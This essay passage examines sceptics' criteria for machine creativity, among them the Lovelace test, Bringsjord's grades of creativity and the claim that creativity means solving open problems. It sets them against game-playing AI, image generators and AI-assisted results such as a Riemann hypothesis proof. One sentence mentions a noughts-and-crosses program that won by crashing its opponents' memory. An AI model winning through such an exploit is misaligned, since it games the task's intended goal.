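Ewert and colleagues also studied a game they called gang warfare, in which agents could kill each other. Every agent has a certain strength, and when two enemies collide the weaker one dies. The researchers evolved the red and blue teams in turn. Blue developed a strategy of retreating and sending out decoys. Red responded with an all-out attack, in which strong agents led and weaker ones sheltered behind them, and trapped Blue in a corner. By Marks's standard this aggression was not creative, because the programmers had made killing one of the options. Nothing the agents did to each other could have met that standard, since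 they could only do what the code allowed.

AlphaGo could not have played Parcheesi either. Its input was a Go board and its output was a Go move, so it had no way to roll dice, move a checker or produce an insult. But the requirement makes sense for programs that can take in many kinds of problem, and these now exist.

Bringsjord counted a success at checkers as mere problem solving, and in the 2020 interview published by Mind Matters he said that Go and checkers have the same formal structure, so the jump from one to the other is not that large. Problem solving is the lowest grade on his scale of creativity, "MacGyver" creativity is the next, and origination is well above both. MacGyver creativity is named after the television hero who improvises gadgets from whatever is to hand. A machine would show it by taking something that people had designed for one set of tasks and doing something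 completely different with it. Bringsjord did not know of any examples. The program described earlier that won at noughts and crosses by crashing its opponents comes close, since it turned a way of naming squares into a way of using up memory, although its purpose was still to win the game.

Marks had already considered a program that seemed to move from game to game. *Introduction to Evolutionary Informatics* describes a research team whose evolutionary programs learned tic-tac-toe in 1993, checkers by 2001 and chess by 2004. The book mostly credits the growing skill of the programmers, who had written a different program each time. That explanation fits DeepMind's AlphaZero less well. In 2017 AlphaZero used one learning method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, learning only by playing against itself. It beat AlphaGo at Go and one of the best chess programs at chess. But AlphaZero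 did not do what Marks asked. DeepMind gave it the rules of each game and trained a separate network for each, so the network that had mastered Go could not play chess.

ARC-AGI-3, a test the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, comes much closer. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. At the launch, the foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve all the games, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*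 (2026).

Marks could fairly object that adapting the setup counts as additional programming, which would rule out the perfect score but not the standard scores. He might also suspect that the companies had trained their models on similar games. That would make the achievement less impressive, but the models would still have to work out the new game. Learning an unfamiliar game without being told the rules is arguably harder than what he asked of AlphaGo, since the rules of Parcheesi are easy to look up.

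Marks's best reply is that the companies were trying to build general problem solvers. A model that works out a strange game has done what its makers trained it to do, just as AlphaGo did when it played Go. This is consistent with the rest of his argument, but it changes the point of the Parcheesi example. Playing Parcheesi would have counted as creative for AlphaGo only because DeepMind had aimed solely at Go. If two programs played Parcheesi equally well and neither contained any code about the game, then on Marks's account only the one whose makers had hoped for less would be creative.

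Marks could avoid this by following Bringsjord and asking what kind of thing the machine has produced, regardless of what its makers hoped for. But by that standard, beating every opponent at Parcheesi would never have been enough to show creativity.

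## Text, pictures and mathematical proofs made by generative models

In December 2022, Marks applied the Lovelace test to GPT-3, a large language model OpenAI introduced in 2020. He asked it "1111*2=?" and it answered 22. He then asked it to solve 3*x+234=567. The correct answer is 111, but GPT-3 answered 123 and, on a second try, 135. It also kept failing on "Does this question contain ten words?" The question has six words, but GPT-3's answers included ten and eleven.

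*Did the GPT3 Chatbot Pass the Lovelace Creativity Test?*, published by Mind Matters, explains why Marks thought sums could test creativity. He wrote that GPT-3's programmers intended it to learn how words are arranged (syntax), not what they mean. Its training text included tutorials on multiplication and algebra. If it had learned algebra from them, it would have gone beyond "syntax training" and therefore beyond what its programmers intended. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa got both sums right, but Marks gave it no credit because he suspected it switched to a separate mode for mathematics.

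Doubling 1111 does not require creativity. Marks's three questions tested whether GPT-3 could use what it had read, which is close to the criterion Mappouras later proposed. Today's leading models answer all three easily.

Marks had already explained why this would not change his mind. AI could learn to do algebra, he wrote, but people would have to train it, and "the creativity required to do the supplementary training of AI comes from humans". He therefore counted GPT-3's wrong answers against the machine but would credit a later model's right answers to its trainers. This is reasonable for sums, because the trainers know the answers, but it is less clear who should get the credit when a model answers a question that none of its trainers could.

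### Stories, pictures and music

Bringsjord made bolder claims in Mind Matters' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve*, an interview transcript published the same month. He said that no machine could take one sentence from him and instantly turn it into a coherent, "at least somewhat gripping" story of 500 words, except perhaps by plagiarism. He also saw "no chance" of a machine solving and explaining a new puzzle such as this one: Ryan has three apples and Jonathan has five, so how many more do they need to reach the seventh prime number? (They need nine, because the seventh prime is 17.)

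Both claims went out of date quickly. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people were soon using it to write stories from a single sentence. Current models also solve puzzles like the one about apples and explain the answer. The stories are unlikely to be plagiarised if the user makes up a strange enough opening sentence, because there will be no existing story to copy.

Readers can disagree about how gripping the stories are. A 500-word story is also a long way from the novel that Bringsjord would accept as a pass. He thinks a great novelist has to understand what it feels like to be someone else, and that machines feel nothing. But he had offered the short story as a much easier task that was still enough to "paralyze a machine".

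He was just as dismissive of machine art. He said programs could more or less copy Mozart, but none had created music that was new, coherent and meaningful. He also said it had proved impossible for them to paint a classical picture with "narrative punch". A few months before the transcript appeared, Jason Allen had won a fine art competition at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, made with the image generator Midjourney.

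Eric Holloway, a senior fellow at Marks's center, argued in Mind Matters in October 2022 that such programs are not creative. In *AI Art Is Not “AI-Generated Art.” It is Engineer-Generated Art*, he credited the artists whose pictures the programs train on and the engineers who build and adjust them. He added that art cannot always be a blend of earlier art, because someone must have made the first art from scratch. That may be true of the first artists, but it doesn't follow that every creative work must start from scratch, and very few works would meet that standard.

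Holloway also proposed training a program repeatedly on its own output to see whether the work gets better or worse. He tried this with a Markov chain rather than an image generator. The chain was a table of how often each letter follows each run of three letters in "The Three Little Pigs". After several rounds, the program mostly repeated the words "the bricks", and Holloway's measure of predictable structure in the text fell from 8.81 bits to 4.93. When he added some randomness, the text became unintelligible. He expected image generators to degrade in the same way because he considered them "no different from the Markov chain" at their core.

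That is a big assumption, although later experiments on model collapse found that much larger models can degrade too. AlphaGo, however, got better by training on its own games, and AlphaZero trained on nothing else. A game has a winner, so the training could favour the moves that worked. Holloway's table learned from its good and bad phrases alike, whereas artists throw out a lot of what they make. Holloway's result shows what happens without selection, but it doesn't show that only people can produce the new material to select from. With pictures, though, people still have to supply much of the judgement about what is good.

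The US Copyright Office, by contrast, holds that someone who only writes prompts is not the author of the resulting picture, because the program determines how to carry them out. In 2023 it refused to register Allen's picture because he would not exclude the parts Midjourney had generated, even though he said he had entered at least 624 prompts and revisions. The office did not call Midjourney an author either, since American copyright protects only human authorship.

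This is a legal position, but it fits the facts better than the phrase "engineer-generated art". Boden would count an unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas as creative. If a user asks for an astronaut riding a horse, the combination comes from the user, but the program produces the composition and the lighting. Its engineers may never see the picture.

### An unsolved problem as the test

Mathematics offers a less subjective standard. In August 2025, Mind Matters' *Is AI Truly Creative?* defined creativity in the same words as Marks and proposed an "undeniable final test". It said an AI would definitively demonstrate creativity by settling any of four famous open problems "without human assistance": Goldbach's conjecture, the twin prime conjecture, the Collatz conjecture or the Riemann hypothesis. It concluded that sceptics should concede once an AI had solved any long-standing problem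 without human guidance.

Asking the question presumably doesn't count as assistance, since the article imagines someone asking an AI to prove Goldbach's conjecture and objects only that the AI would reply that no proof exists.

A result from an internal OpenAI model soon challenged the broader condition. In May 2026 the model disproved a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about the unit distance problem. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points on a flat surface that can be exactly one unit apart. Three points can form an equilateral triangle, which gives three pairs. Four points can form two such triangles that share a side, which gives five. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than *n*. The model showed that some arrangements have more pairs than he thought possible.

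Marks responded in Mind Matters' *What AI Has and Hasn’t Solved Recently in Math*. He called the work "jaw-dropping" and found it even more astonishing that OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics. He objected that the unit distance problem remains unsolved because nobody yet knows the true maximum. He is right, but the conjecture is still false. He also denied that this was the first prominent open problem AI had solved autonomously, since AI tools had already helped to solve about 100 of Erdős's problems. His evidence for autonomy is weaker than he suggests. He quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on problems that AI had solved "more or less autonomously", but Tao's point was that people had already solved them years before.

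Marks mainly argued that the result showed "horizontal" innovation, which combines known ideas, not the "vertical" kind, which requires raw creativity. His example of horizontal innovation is the intermittent windscreen wiper, which Robert Kearns invented after thinking about how eyelids blink. His vertical examples include Newton's calculus, relativity and Claude Shannon's information theory. As Marks describes it, OpenAI's model brought tools from another branch of mathematics to a problem in geometry, which he called a "wonderful marriage of ideas".

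This concedes a good deal, because in 2020 Marks had given the program that designed the bent-wire antenna no credit for the creativity of the result, and now he was crediting AI with "very impressive" innovation of a lower grade. The new standard also excludes much of what Mind Matters had called true creativity nine months earlier, such as the work of Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem through a connection between two existing areas of mathematics, and Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture with a method that Richard Hamilton had introduced. Both men added important ideas of their own, but neither founded a field as Shannon did. Marks admits that the boundary can be fuzzy.

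In July 2026 a second famous conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, turned out to be false. It is about polynomial maps, which take each point in a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial map can undo the first. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample he had obtained with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reported that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem and that the model had worked on it during the football World Cup final.

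There are infinitely many polynomial maps, so anyone looking for a counterexample has to narrow the search. Mind Matters had said the spark that narrows a search to a promising idea "still comes from a human mind". Choosing the problem doesn't narrow the search for an answer. Unless Alpöge supplied an idea that narrowed it, the model must have done so.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, four months later, was a large exception if, as sceptics might suspect, AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which could reward searching more than insight. Mind Matters can't consistently dismiss disproofs as uncreative, because its first example of human creativity was Hannah Cairo, who at 17 disproved a conjecture that had been open for 40 years.

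### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis was one of the feats that Marks and his co-authors had asked for in 2017. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. These points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis made with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day, the communities that develop Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate programs had checked the proof itself.

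*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's statement about who did what. Alpöge had been trying to combine two very different ideas that appeared together in a "toy setting", a simplified version of the problem. He then guided the work to the matching situation in the full problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude began to leave me in awe", and near the end it "far outpaced" him. He and Claude also produced the Lean version together.

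He says there were tens of such moments near the end and describes one. The proof builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. Stepanov used multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, which mathematicians can find by differentiating. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so they have no obvious equivalent. The new proof builds a substitute by chaining together operations called theta lifts. For a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, so the chain gets longer as *X* increases. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

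Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so he has a reason to be generous to it. But his account makes clear how much he did himself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stressed that the proof took months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. Marcus also thinks current AI could not have done it alone. That is harder to know, because one success with Alpöge's help does not show what would have happened without that help.

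So the proof does not meet the condition that Mind Matters set for the four famous problems, because a person chose the approach and guided the work for months. The unit distance result has a much better claim to meet the broader condition, since the conjecture had stood for 80 years and OpenAI announced that its model had worked autonomously. Marks disputed that it was the first such result but not that the model had done the work. In October OpenAI released hundreds more results at once, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine article summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

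Alpöge's part in the proof gives little support to Marks's argument, though, because Marks credits programmers, and Alpöge contributed as a mathematician working with the finished model. His contribution reduces Claude's share of the credit without increasing the share of the people who built Claude.

It was also the kind of partnership that Bringsjord had said did not exist. In the 2022 transcript, he challenged believers in AI to produce a machine that could at least join people in making meaningful contributions to mathematics, and added that "it's never happened". He argued that mathematicians reason about infinite objects, which cannot fit into a finite algorithm. But a mathematician's proof about infinitely many numbers is also finite, as is the enormous proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which covers infinitely many zeros. Bringsjord's stronger example was the invention of new axioms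 for very large infinite sets, which a proof from existing axioms doesn't address.

An earlier result about the zeta function fits Marks's wording better. Claude failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but found this result, which Anthropic called the "unintended byproduct" of the original request. The result went beyond intent if intent means having a particular output in mind, but not if it means wanting the program to do mathematics.

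It may take years to settle whether the November proof is vertical innovation in Marks's sense. In March, Tao said that proving the hypothesis would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unlinked areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Only a new type of mathematics would clearly count as vertical. Alpöge describes the proof as a combination of ideas. Other mathematicians have barely begun to understand the argument, because written versions of it ran to more than 250,000 pages.

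In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a fellow researcher who told him, less than a week after the news, that AI is incapable of genuine creativity because no AI has come up with a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. Asking a great question is creative, but Wiles, Perelman and Cairo became famous for answering questions that other people had asked.

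### Credit for answers that nobody knew

The 2025 condition is hard to reconcile with what Marks wrote about GPT-3. If trainers deserve the credit for whatever a model learns to do, they would also deserve it for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, even if nobody helped the model find it. Solving an open problem could then never show that an AI is creative. Marks doesn't have to agree with everything Mind Matters publishes, so he could reject the condition.

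Marks could also accept it by distinguishing skills that the trainers have from results that nobody has. Someone who trains a model to do algebra can work out that x is 111, but nobody at OpenAI could have told the model how to refute Erdős. The distinction is sensible, but he would have to give up his argument about AlphaGo, because nobody at DeepMind could have told it to play move 37.

In May 2026 he used a third standard. He wrote that he would concede vertical innovation when AI has "the equivalent of a true flash of genius", and that he had seen no evidence of one. He did not explain how anyone would recognise such a flash in a machine. For Gauss and Tesla, he relied on their own descriptions of how an idea had come to them. For the √*X* suggestion, the description comes from Alpöge, who watched it arrive and then asked what else the answer could have been.
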